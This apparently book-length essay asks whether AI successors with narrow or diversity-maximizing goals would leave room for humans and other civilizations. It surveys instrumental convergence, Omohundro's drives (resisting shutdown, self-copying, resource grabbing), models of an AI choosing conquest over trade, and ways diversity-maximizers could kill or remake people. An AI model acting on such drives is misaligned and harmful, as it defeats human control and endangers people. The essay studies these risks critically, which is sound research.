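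The same critic thought that people who love varied experiences might keep that love, because they will be reluctant to accept a philosophy that does away with such experiences. If so, the values people end up with will depend on the views they start with. Someone who begins by guarding against oversimplification could keep most of their values, while someone convinced from the start that morality must be simple could lose nearly all of them.

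*Value systematization* gives a reason to expect some simplification. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and an agent might come to see its many values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Experiments can show that a physical theory is too simple, but on Yudkowsky's view, as Carlsmith explains it, nothing comparable corrects our values. Carlsmith gives the example of classical and negative utilitarians, who have similar brains and ways of thinking and even belong to the same blogging communities. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty.

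Dai later clarified that he was using reflection as one example of what our actual values might be, to show that their messy evolutionary origin doesn't prove they are complex. He did not claim that they are simple. His point about their origin is right, and it leaves open whether simple goals must miss most of what we care about.

Suppose a pluralist reflects for years and gives up every value except the conviction that there should be many kinds of civilization, each with a fair share of the galaxy. Her values are now about as simple as the square-root agent's, but she is as much of a pluralist as ever. She would still object to the galaxy of cathedrals, but she couldn't object that its maker's goal was too simple, because her own is simpler.

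Simplicity explains why a goal that nobody chose with care is likely to leave out most of what people value, but not why an AI that makes paperclips would be a threat. "Make up to a hundred paperclips" is only a few words longer than "make paperclips", but an AI with the longer goal could finish in an afternoon and leave the galaxy's resources for everyone else.

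## Goals that always want more resources

A paperclip maximizer could use every atom in the galaxy to make more paperclips, including the atoms in people's homes. Perhaps this unlimited demand for resources is what people really fear in a single-goal successor. A pluralist could live alongside a machine that made paperclips on one small moon and never needed more.

### Why so many goals call for matter and energy

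The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even AI systems with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. If he is right, designers cannot solve the problem just by avoiding strange goals like making paperclips. Omohundro's published paper (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviors into the robot, because they help it win. It cannot win games while it is off, and with more computers it can search more moves ahead.

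*Basic AI drives*, on the LessWrong Wiki, explains that time, space, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, because an AI can turn them into extra hardware, backups and protection. Even a purely intellectual goal can lead an AI to seek more resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, an idea called *instrumental convergence*.

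Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the idea into a mathematical model, which *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares ran at the time. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent spends resources across the regions, and its choices affect how each region changes and what resources the agent has at the next step.

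Suppose humans live in a region whose state doesn't matter to the AI. The AI would gain 4 units of resources by trading with them. Taking the region would yield 7 units but use up 4 in fighting, for a net gain of 3, so the AI trades. If better weapons reduce the resources used in fighting to 2, the AI gains 5 by taking the region, and it stops trading. MIRI concludes from the model that these agents cooperate only while they gain more by it than by force, and that they leave humans alone only if their utility functions give some value to the regions where humans live. Even that may not be enough, because an AI could value our region most if it were turned into something else, such as a car park.

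The model depends on a neat division into regions and on specific rules for how resources grow. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a result that requires fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices leading to one of finitely many outcomes. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he represents them with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance.

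Suppose the galaxy could end up full of paperclips, gardens or cathedrals. One action keeps all three outcomes possible, and another leaves only paperclips. The first action is at least as good for every agent, and better for the two thirds that don't like paperclips best. But now suppose one action keeps paperclips and gardens possible, and the other keeps gardens and cathedrals possible. Agents that like paperclips best will choose the first and agents that like cathedrals best will choose the second, so we can't predict the AI's choice just from knowing that it seeks power.

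Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, which limits how much we can predict from instrumental convergence alone. The limit matters less if an AI has a good chance of absolute power. An action that keeps every outcome within reach is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent wants. This doesn't require unlimited greed, because utility has a maximum when there are finitely many outcomes.

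*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue some power from the claim that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for AI catastrophe needs the second, much stronger claim. Most people pursue money to some extent, but very few try to take over the world. How much power an agent seeks depends partly on how much it values additional resources.

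### Four appetites compared

Four hypothetical agents each have 100 units of matter. If x is the amount of matter an agent has, the linear agent's utility is x and the square-root agent's is √x. The bounded agent's utility is x/(1+x), which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. The collector's utility is x up to 100 and stays at 100 after that.

Each agent could fight a war that would leave it with 10,000 units if it won and nothing if it lost. It breaks even when the chance of winning, multiplied by its utility with 10,000 units, equals its present utility.

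| Agent | Utility with 100 units | Utility with 10,000 units | Break-even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Square-root | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Bounded | 0.9901 | 0.9999 | 99.02% |
| Collector | 100 | 100 | 100% |

With 100 times as much matter, the linear agent's score rises 100-fold, the square-root agent's 10-fold, and the bounded agent's by about 1 per cent. These ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point, but the chance of winning at which each agent would break even on a war does not. The linear agent would start a war even with a 98 per cent chance of losing, while the bounded agent would start one only if it was almost sure to win.

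The first three agents behave the same way when there is no risk. If seizing a star uses 1 unit of matter and yields 2, all three will seize it, because each prefers 101 units to 100. A goal with diminishing returns can make an agent cautious about risk, but the agent will still want more resources.

The same is true of the agent that divides its matter among three kinds of civilization and adds up the square roots of the amounts. With N units split evenly, its utility is √(3N), which is 6 for 12 units and 60 for 1,200. One more unit adds 0.24 when the agent has 12 units and 0.025 when it has 1,200. The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent always has a reason to take another unit from somebody else. Its preference for variety affects how it divides its matter but doesn't stop it from wanting more.

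By contrast, an agent that cared only about proportions would rank (4,4,4) and (400,400,400) equally, so it could stop collecting once the shares were even. But it would then have a reason to interfere with anyone who made them uneven again.

### The collector's doubts

A collector that wants only 100 paperclips may still be unsafe, because an agent can rarely be certain that it has what it wants. Bostrom raised this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI that wants a million paperclips. Suppose the collector's utility is 1 if it has at least 100 sound paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded.

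If each clip has an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, 100 clips give the collector a 37 per cent chance of success. One spare raises that to 73 per cent, and five spares raise it to 99.93 per cent. With ten spares, the chance of failure is below one in 50 million.

By then, the collector faces greater risks than faulty clips. Its camera might be miscounting, its memory might be wrong, or someone might melt the clips down while it isn't looking. It could build more cameras, then guards for the cameras, then a defence against asteroids. Each precaution makes success a little more likely, and the collector has no other use for the matter. An agent with a modest goal could therefore end up using a whole galaxy's resources to protect a small box of paperclips.

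The collector would stop if it became completely certain, or if each new precaution created as much risk as it removed. For example, a war with humanity over raw materials might endanger the box far more than a miscount would, but this would protect humans only while they could fight back.

### What would hold an agent back

A penalty can restrain an agent if it takes away something the agent cares about. Suppose we subtract 0.001 from the collector's utility for every spare clip. The fifth spare raises the chance of success by 0.0034, so it is worth making, but the sixth adds only 0.0006, so the collector stops at 105 clips. The penalty has to cover everything the collector might do, though, because if it applies only to clips, the collector will build cameras.

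Other values can also lead an agent to use fewer resources on making sure one goal is met. A collector that liked gardens would at some point rather plant one than guard its box against asteroids. But if it always wants more gardens, it has a new reason to take land. A value limits how much an agent tries to take only if, by that value, it is better for others to keep their resources than for the agent to have them.

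Respect for other people's claims is a value of that kind, and an agent may not need much of it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in reply to Soares's parable about titanium cubes. He said that people care a little about cows getting what cows actually want, and would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weak creatures. He thinks AIs could easily have a little of the same concern, especially if their preferences are a messy collection with many parts, because each part adds a chance that some kindness is included.

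Even a tiny share of the galaxy's resources could support a great deal. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a millionth of it is at least 100,000 stars. A trillionth is at least a tenth of a star, and less than a billionth of the sun's light sustains life on Earth.

Soares accepted that even a trillionth might give people who are alive today an enjoyable future if the AI cared in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would. An AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to wish for anything sensible. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and then have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Christiano answered that ordinary people who want to help someone will notice if that person hates the help, and will try something else. That seems right about people, but the dispute is about whether an AI's concern would have the same form. Another participant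 pointed out that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty.

Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

### One perspective per region

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds don't care whether very different minds get to live and pursue their own aims. A superintelligence without that concern would probably keep wanting more resources, and would use its head start to take everything within reach. No other civilization could then exist in its region of the universe, including tolerant ones that would have welcomed a few strange neighbours.

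If an agent always gains from more matter, gives no weight to what anyone else would do with it, and is strong enough to take it, then it has no reason to leave any. The "probably" in the argument matters, though, because a goal could be indifferent to others and also easy to satisfy. Whether an agent with such a goal still took more would depend entirely on how it handled its doubts.

This argument is about who gets to act, not how varied their creations are. An AI that staged endlessly varied puppet shows would shut out other perspectives as thoroughly as one that made cubes.

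Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving absolute power to a mind that cares nothing for variety. Its desire for ever more resources can't be the objection by itself, because humans have that desire too. In the words of Soares's parable, we "never saturate", and from the cube maximizer's point of view our expansion is as complete a disaster as paperclips would be from ours. Elsewhere on the same page, they say that a diverse civilization might one day choose to create minds that care nothing for variety, with suitable guardrails. Such a civilization could give the cube maximizer a moon.

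### Would a successor be so dull?

When Soares asked what he was missing about people like Sutton, Christiano summarized their view. In this view, examples like paperclips and endlessly repeated patterns make it seem foolish to respect an AI's wishes, but only because they unrealistically assume that AIs would make something sterile. An AI's desires might be as varied and arbitrary as other products of selection, including human desires. If "paperclips" stands for something rich and strange that humans can't appreciate, it is easier to imagine trading places with the AIs and to think that we owe them some consideration.

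Christiano found this much more compelling for someone who thinks that similar processes shape human and AI values. He had earlier been less convinced by the optimists' comparison of AIs with children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs with corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its version of profit.

Soares said he had written the puppet shows to answer this point, since they are alien and complicated but still horrifying. Christiano thought they horrify us because the values behind them sound silly and because the AI kills everyone first. He may be right about the parable, but a richer goal doesn't solve the pluralist's problem. Even if the AI made magnificent art, it would be the only artist if it needed the entire galaxy to make it.

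Pressman argues against the sterile picture in more detail. Besides his 90 per cent estimate for boredom, he gives a 90 per cent chance in *Varieties of Doom* that AI successors would keep actively learning. Several successful AI agents, including some that play Minecraft, choose their own next lessons, and he expects any good general design to do the same. He also gives an 80 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, 90 per cent that there would be many of them rather than one, and 80 per cent that they would avoid *wireheading*, which means tampering with their own reward signal instead of doing anything worthwhile. If these five were independent, the chance of all five would be about 47 per cent. They probably aren't, since a design that gets bored is also likely to keep learning, so the joint chance may be higher.

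These are one person's tentative guesses, and they concern what successors would do with resources rather than how much they would take. Boredom and curiosity might even lead successors to take more. An agent that eventually tires of every galaxy needs new ones, and Minsky's mathematician destroys the Earth to learn something. Pressman's estimate that there would be many successors is more relevant to whether they would shut others out, but many copies with the same goal could cooperate to do that as well as one could.

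### Does competition eliminate simple goals?

A 2026 dispute was about whether a superintelligence would keep a goal like making paperclips. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace grants that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect a realistic process of training, self-improvement and competition to produce one.

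The essay argues that an AI that valued paperclips would eventually lose to a rival that directly valued intelligence and having more options. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so as the AI's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new terms. It would also have to keep resisting changes to itself that would make its motives more useful. The rival would have to do neither. The essay also appeals to human history, in which evolution gave us a craving for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and these grew into rockets and abstract mathematics once we became clever.

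Some critics thought the essay did not address the orthogonality thesis, which they understand as a claim about which minds somebody could build. To them, it was obvious that competition favours some goals over others. Others doubted that competition favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so the winners might be only as clever as they need to be. They noted that ants do very well, and that the most successful colonizers of space could be simple probes that copy themselves and consume whatever energy they find, like locusts. Defenders answered that intelligence is worth the energy it uses, since humans have outcompeted every other species on Earth, and that a fleet with a good strategy would beat a swarm without one.

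The hardest case for *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is an AI that eliminates all its competitors early, because its simple goal then doesn't have to survive endless competition. Lumpenspace admits that this is the crux, but replies that a ruler without rivals still has to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats, and that intelligence helps with all three. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds for a time and then fell apart. But an AI can use intelligence to guard a goal without valuing intelligence for its own sake, and neither empire could make exact copies of its rulers.

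The essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes. This makes the argument easier to test than most claims about the far future.

Whoever is right, the successor's appetite for resources would be much the same. Lumpenspace doesn't expect a real superintelligence to use the stars for paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars". The locusts would consume the same stars with less thought. Competition may well eliminate paperclip makers, but it is unlikely to favour agents that leave resources for others.

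### How much value a narrow goal captures

A successor might turn out to be conscious, curious and easily bored. Pressman suggests that a future with successors close to humans in temperament might be worth about 70 per cent as much as one in which humans colonized the universe themselves, but stresses that deliberately bringing this about by having them kill us would still be an atrocity.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less optimistic that any civilization could easily achieve so much of the available value. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and that even a future that looks like a utopia by common-sense standards could miss nearly all of it. One reason is that value may be the product of several factors. If there are five and a civilization gets halfway on each, it achieves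 only about 3 per cent of the possible value. To reach 70 per cent, it would need about 93 per cent on every factor.

If this argument is right, a successor that pursued one narrow goal would almost certainly lose most of what matters, even if the goal was good. But the argument also applies to human civilizations, and it is weaker if goods add up instead of multiplying. With five equally important goods that add up, a successor that fully achieved one and ignored the rest would still get 20 per cent of the possible value.

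### The combination that shuts others out

An agent that always wants more resources is dangerous to other people when it has a use for what they hold, gives too little weight to their keeping it, and can take it. This applies whether the agent's goal is simple or complex, but a complex goal has more parts that could be open-ended. If an AI had 1,000 separate drives, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be over 99.99 per cent. A single open-ended drive would keep the AI collecting matter after it had satisfied all the others.

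Christiano's argument about kindness has the same structure, so a messy AI might well have both an open-ended drive and some concern for its neighbours. The outcome would depend on the form of that concern. Suppose the AI always wants more titanium cubes. If it gives each star left to humans a fixed value slightly below that of a star turned into cubes, humans get nothing. If its concern has diminishing returns, and it values the first star left to humans as much as two stars of cubes, humans keep at least that one. This concern could be very small compared with the value of 100 billion stars of cubes, and the AI would still want cubes as much as ever.

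## What an agent that maximized diversity would do

An AI that cared only slightly about its neighbours might leave them a star or two, but a pluralist could hope for more from an AI that valued variety for its own sake. A *diversity measure* is a rule that scores how varied a collection is, and a *diversity maximizer* is an agent whose utility is the world's score on such a measure. Ecologists have argued over these measures since the mid-twentieth century, and economists and computer scientists have added their own. The measures often give conflicting results, and maximizing most of them would produce strange outcomes.

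### Counting kinds

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of kinds. It ignores how common each kind is, so a species with one surviving member counts as much as a species with a billion.

*Shannon entropy* depends on how common each kind is. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the collection, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is the smallest average number of bits that can record the kind of a member drawn at random. Four equally common kinds have an entropy of 2 bits. The exponential of the entropy, which in base 2 is 2 raised to that power, gives the equivalent number of equally common kinds, in this case 2² = 4.

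The *inverse Simpson* measure is 1 divided by Σ pᵢ², the chance that two members drawn at random belong to the same kind. With four equal kinds, that chance is ¼, so the measure is again 4.

| Galaxy | Number of kinds | Exponential of entropy | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds, 25% each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One kind at 91%, nine at 1% each | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |

An agent that counted kinds would choose the lopsided galaxy, but one that used either of the other measures would choose the even galaxy by a wide margin.

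All three measures are *Hill numbers*, given by the formula (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). Setting q to 0 gives the number of kinds, letting it approach 1 gives the exponential of entropy, and setting it to 2 gives inverse Simpson. Raising q gives rare kinds less weight. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), the Hill numbers are the only measures that meet a short list of natural requirements when every kind is completely unlike every other. One requirement is that N equally common kinds should score N. But the requirements don't determine q, and the lopsided galaxy can score anything from 1.10 to 10 depending on which q we pick.

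The economists Nehring and Puppe complain in *Diversity* that nobody has explained what q represents. They suggest measuring the variety a visitor would encounter. A visitor who meets two random inhabitants can expect to meet 1.75 kinds in the even galaxy and 1.17 in the lopsided one. After a hundred meetings, the expected numbers are 4 and about 6.7. The measures rank the galaxies differently partly because they correspond to visits of different lengths.

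### Taking account of similarity

Ten kinds of grass make a duller meadow than ten plants from different families, but the Hill numbers cannot tell these meadows apart. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, use measures that can, which Leinster had proposed with Christina Cobbold in 2012. Each pair of kinds gets a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The *ordinariness* of kind i, written (Zp)ᵢ, is its average similarity to an individual drawn at random. The diversity of the collection is 1 divided by the average ordinariness of its members. As with the Hill numbers there is a choice of q, which here determines the type of average:

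D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Their example is a pond with one species of newt and two similar species of frog. If each species made up a third of the population, two thirds of the animals would be frogs, so we would expect the most diverse mixture to be more than a third newts. If the frog species have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the newt, the most diverse mixture is about 47 per cent newts and 26 per cent of each frog.

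Leinster and Meckes prove that, for any fixed list of kinds with fixed similarities, a single mixture gets the highest possible score on these measures for every value of q. People who disagree about how much rare species count can therefore agree on the best pond. An AI with complete control over a fixed list of civilizations would not have to choose a value of q to find the most diverse mixture.

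This is less comforting than it sounds, because an AI that can invent new civilizations doesn't have a fixed list, and the best mixture may leave some kinds out altogether. Suppose cultures A and B have nothing in common, and a hybrid culture has a similarity of 0.7 to each. In a galaxy that is half A and half B, a member of A has an average similarity of 0.5 to a random inhabitant. A newly arrived hybrid would have an average similarity of 0.7, so it would be the most typical inhabitant even though it was the only hybrid. With q set to 2, the galaxy scores 2 without hybrids and 1.55 if A, B and the hybrids each make up a third of the population, so a maximizer would get rid of the hybrids.

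Martin Weitzman's 1992 measure depends on the distances between items, not on how common they are. We build the collection one item at a time, and each new item adds its distance from the nearest item already there. The total can depend on the order. Suppose A and F are 21 apart, and D is 13 from A and 8 from F. If we start with A and add F and then D, we get 21 + 8 = 29. If we add D before F, we get 13 + 8 = 21. Weitzman's measure takes the largest total, so the collection scores 29.

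Nehring and Puppe introduced a different approach in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They give each attribute of the items a weight and add up the weights of all the attributes found in the collection, counting each attribute once however many items have it. One of their examples uses whales, rhinos and sharks. Suppose each animal has distinctive features worth 4, being a mammal is worth 2, and being a fish is worth 2. A whale and a shark together score 12. A whale and a rhino score only 10, because "mammal" counts once for the pair.

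### Testing the measures

With so many measures available, one might hope to eliminate the bad ones by writing down what any good measure must do. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three axioms for collections of a fixed size:

- **Monotonicity:** if some items move further apart and none move closer together, diversity goes up.
- **Uniqueness:** a collection is less diverse with a copy of one of its items than with something new in the copy's place.
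- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the distances make only tiny changes in the score.

None of the fourteen existing measures they checked met all three axioms. Average distance, which is probably the most widely used, fails uniqueness. If we place 16 points in a square to maximize their average distance, four points end up on top of one another in each corner. The Leinster–Cobbold measures fail uniqueness too. Equal thirds of A, B and the hybrid culture score 1.55, but replacing every hybrid with another member of B raises the score to 1.80.

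Mironov and Prokhorenkova then constructed two measures that meet all three axioms. One of them finds, for each possible size of sub-collection, the one whose distances have the largest product, and adds up these products. A copy is at distance zero from its original, so any sub-collection with both in it contributes nothing. Both measures are *NP-hard* to compute, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large collections. They might still be usable for a hundred films on a recommendation page, but an AI measuring the diversity of a galaxy would have to rely on an approximation, which could have faults of its own.

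A diversity measure can satisfy every listed requirement and still give the wrong result in a case nobody considered. Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, starts from four axioms, two of which are close to Mironov and Prokhorenkova's monotonicity and continuity. The other two require that a new item always adds diversity while a copy adds none, and that switching from kilometres to light-years never changes which of two collections is more diverse. He found measures that satisfy all four, then noticed that they give the wrong result in a simple case. Two items are 1 unit apart, and a third is added whose distances from them sum to 2. If the third item is 1 unit from each, the set scores 2. If it is ½ from one and 1½ from the other, the set scores about 2.32, even though the third item is now closer to repeating one of the originals.

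Dowden fixed this with a fifth axiom, which favours a third item at equal distances from the first two. But when he extended the axiom in the obvious way to larger collections, it contradicted the others. Under the extended axiom, every copy of an item counts towards whether a new item is evenly placed, whereas the original axioms imply that copies make no difference. His final measure seems to give sensible results, but he calls that part of the work speculative.

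Pairwise distances also don't capture everything about a group's diversity. We can describe each civilization by its answers to four yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes. Nehring and Puppe compare a group with the answers 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110 to a group with 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In both groups, any two civilizations differ on exactly two questions, so every measure based on pairwise distances gives the groups the same score. Yet every civilization in the second group answers no to the second question, while the first group includes both answers to every question. The two measures that meet Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axioms use only pairwise distances, so they can't distinguish these groups either.

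### Each measure at its maximum

A conservationist who uses a slightly flawed measure of diversity to choose between two forests will usually choose well, because both options are forests. A diversity maximizer chooses among everything it could make, and it will find whatever scores too high on its measure.

The Hill numbers, for example, don't specify what a kind is. A tile with 20 squares, each black or white, can have 1,048,576 different patterns. If every pattern is a kind, a million tiles can all be different and score a million on all three measures in the table, while a galaxy with ten thousand equally common kinds of civilization scores only ten thousand. The agent could therefore fill the galaxy with serial numbers, no two alike, or with larger tiles coloured at random, since random patterns with enough squares almost never repeat.

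A similarity-sensitive measure avoids this but doesn't help much. Let the similarity of two tiles be the share of squares on which they match. The complete set of 1,048,576 patterns then scores 2, because two random tiles match on half their squares on average. No collection of these tiles can score higher. But one all-black tile and one all-white tile also score 2 as a pair, so the agent would have no reason to make more than those two.

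An agent that counts kinds of experience would want at least one instance of each, including every distinct form of agony. Nehring and Puppe's attributes have the same problem if each kind of experience carries some weight. *The reified referent* raises a related worry for someone who cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness, which is that valuing variety can be a reason to widen the range of experience at the bad end as well as the good one.

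An agent that maximized diversity would see no value in adding a second life of the same kind as an existing one. Many people have some sympathy with this. *Population ethics and the value of variety* asks readers to compare ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten who are all different, and suggests that many will feel the second group is more valuable. But someone can think that the tenth identical person adds less without thinking that she adds nothing. If two distant towns lived in exactly the same way, an agent that counted ways of life would see no loss in the destruction of one of them.

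The agent might still keep the second town as a spare. In Nehring and Puppe's account of conservation, the value of saving a species depends on the chance that nothing else with its attributes will survive. Suppose each town has an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out. Their shared way of life then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with one town and a 99 per cent chance with both. The second town adds a tenth as much value as the first would alone, and it would add none if the agent could make the first one safe.

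An agent maximizing a measure that depends on shares could also raise its score by killing people. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change, because the proportions stay the same. Suppose the lopsided galaxy has 100 billion people, with 91 billion in the majority and 1 billion in each minority. If the agent killed 90 billion members of the majority, all ten kinds would be equally common, and the galaxy's inverse Simpson score would rise from 1.21 to 10.

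The agent could get the same score without killing anyone by remaking 81 billion members of the majority, 9 billion into each minority way of life. It could raise the score to 100 billion by remaking everyone so that no two people were of the same kind. None of these measures accounts for whether people wanted to change or had chosen to be alike. Leinster and Meckes describe the mathematical problem as choosing the abundances of species when we have "complete control" over them. That assumption is harmless in a theorem, but a diversity maximizer would have a reason to seek such control.

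### Variety of what?

So far the agent has been collecting civilizations, tiles and experiences as if it made little difference which. A pluralist may want variety in objects, experiences, values or agents, and these can come apart completely. Imagine four worlds:

- **The museum:** an unconscious AI looks after 1,000 different sculptures.
- **The dreamer:** one mind, kept in a plain box, dreams 1,000 different lives.
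- **The dormitory:** 1,000 people who want different things lie in identical beds in a dreamless sleep, and a machine with no aims of its own keeps them alive.
- **The factory:** 1,000 designs of unconscious robot, each acting on its own, all make identical paperclips.

The table gives the number of kinds in each world, counting only what the world contains besides the minds and machines themselves as objects.

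| World | Objects | Experiences | Values | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dreamer | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormitory | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Factory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

Each world does well in one respect and terribly in the others. The museum is full of variety, but someone who feared a single agent in control should still dislike it. Nobody in the dormitory can act on what they want, so it offers nothing to someone who wanted many ways of life.

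The variety of people's values can in principle be measured. Matthias Ammann and colleagues (2025) apply Nehring and Puppe's approach to sets of preferences. An attribute of a preference might be that it ranks a particular option first, so a group in which every option is someone's first choice has more of these attributes than a group that agrees. But such a measure depends on what people want and not on whether they get it, so an agent that maximized it would have a reason to cause disagreement but no reason to help anyone.

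Adding the four scores doesn't guarantee a good society either. A galaxy that combined the museum, the dreamer, the dormitory and the factory would score well on all four, but no one in it would have a life we would want.

### Counting only the differences that matter

The natural fix is to tell the agent to count only differences that matter, and not, for example, which squares on a tile are black. Nehring and Puppe's measure is a good way to test this idea because its weights specify exactly how much each attribute matters.

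Noise is easy to exclude from a measure of diversity. If the patterns on tiles have a weight of zero, a million tiles with different patterns score no higher than a single tile.

Torments are harder, because giving agony a weight of zero only stops the agent from creating it for the sake of variety. The agent still has no reason to relieve agony, and a creature in agony may have other attributes that do carry weight, like an unusual kind of courage. We would like to give agony a negative weight, but Nehring and Puppe require every weight to be at least zero. They have a good reason, which is that their measure is meant to ensure that an item never adds more diversity to a larger collection than to a smaller one within it. If agony had a weight of −100, adding a creature in agony would take 100 points from a happy collection but nothing from the same collection with such a creature already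 in it, so it would add more to the larger collection than to the smaller one.

Each attribute counts only once, so the agent loses 100 points for the first victim and none for the next billion. To count every victim, the agent needs a separate total for suffering, unrelated to diversity.

Fixing the duplicate case creates a similar problem. We could give each person a unique attribute, such as being Ann, with a weight of 1. Ann and her exact copy would then both count. But if only these attributes had weight, the score would be the number of people, and a galaxy of identical Anns would score as well as any other galaxy with the same population. Giving weight to shared attributes as well would make variety count again, but someone would have to decide how many additional people are worth one new attribute.

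To discourage the agent from remaking people by force, we could add an attribute for living in a way one has chosen. But one free person would be enough for the agent to get full credit, so we would again need a separate attribute for each person to make everyone's freedom count.

So the repairs that protect people rely on concerns other than variety. The weights can also encode goals that no pluralist would recognize. If being a paperclip has a weight of 1 and every other attribute has a weight of 0, the result meets Nehring and Puppe's definition of a diversity function. An agent that maximized it would want one paperclip to exist.

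Every possible attribute needs a weight. An attribute can belong to any group of items, so n items allow 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Nehring and Puppe describe ways to reduce the number by assuming that the attributes follow a pattern. If we describe civilizations by ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,024 possible civilizations and 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 possible attributes. Allowing only attributes defined by combinations of answers to particular questions leaves 59,049. If the characteristics also contribute independently, about 30 numbers are enough to work out the rest.

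Thirty numbers would make a short goal, so we can't conclude from the number of possible attributes alone that the agent's goal must be complex. But someone has to choose the ten characteristics and define them, and the definitions could be long, as with the square-root agent's "kinds of civilization". If the list leaves out consciousness, an unconscious galaxy can get the highest possible score. The phrase "maximize diversity" is short because it omits these choices and definitions, and including them brings back most of the complexity of human values.

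Nehring and Puppe note an argument by the economist Stefan Baumgärtner that we can't measure diversity without a prior value judgement. William MacAskill's recent proposal about the value of variety faces the same issue. It uses a map of possible experiences, on which similar experiences lie close together. Each region of the map can contribute only a limited amount of value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* reports that MacAskill admits the map doesn't rest on any independent fact.

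Once we have fixed the weights, a measure of diversity has definite consequences. The most important is that each additional thing of the same kind adds less than the one before. But that doesn't determine which things are worth having.

### Diversity as one value among several

A pluralist can fairly answer that people who value diversity don't want an agent that maximizes it alone. They also value happiness, freedom and knowledge, and would never give up all of these for slightly more diversity. Nehring and Puppe's own model of conservation likewise defines society's utility at each moment as the diversity of the surviving species plus the utility of what people consume. Society chooses the policy with the highest expected total over time, giving less weight to later years, so it would let a beetle species die out if saving it meant giving up too much consumption.

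MacAskill's proposal, which he developed with Christian Tarsney, also gives variety a limited role. Forethought's *The Saturation View* compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In one, the lives are all very good and all different. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Average welfare is slightly higher in the world of copies, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. His principle is that variety improves a world if other things are equal and the lives are excellent, so it gives no reason to add a torment for the sake of completeness.

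In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that two identical blissful lives are a lot better than one, and that each further copy adds a little less. He treats almost identical lives the same way, so an agent that maximized diversity couldn't make a life count as new just by changing the colour of an object in the background.

The view is partly a response to the opposite danger, a future with too little variety. A forum version of *The Saturation View* explains that, on many theories of population ethics, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to make replicas of a small number of beings. A pluralist who wants to avoid that future has a good reason to include variety somewhere in the successor's goal.

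The outcome depends on how variety enters the goal, though. Suppose an agent can turn each unit of matter into either excellent lives, which add 10 to its utility, or 1,000 tiles, each with a new pattern. If we simply add 0.02 for every kind of thing that exists, a unit of tiles adds 20. The agent then makes only tiles, even though it values happiness and the bonus for variety looks tiny. We could lower the bonus to 0.001, but the agent might then find a way to fit more tiles into each unit by making them smaller.

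MacAskill's restriction to excellent lives prevents this, because tiles aren't lives. A bonus for each new kind of excellent life would also be much harder to exploit, since excellent lives take a lot of resources to make. But to count these lives, the agent would first need to know what makes a life excellent, and a mistake about that could do as much harm as a mistake in the weights.

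## Whether a diversity maximizer would satisfy pluralists

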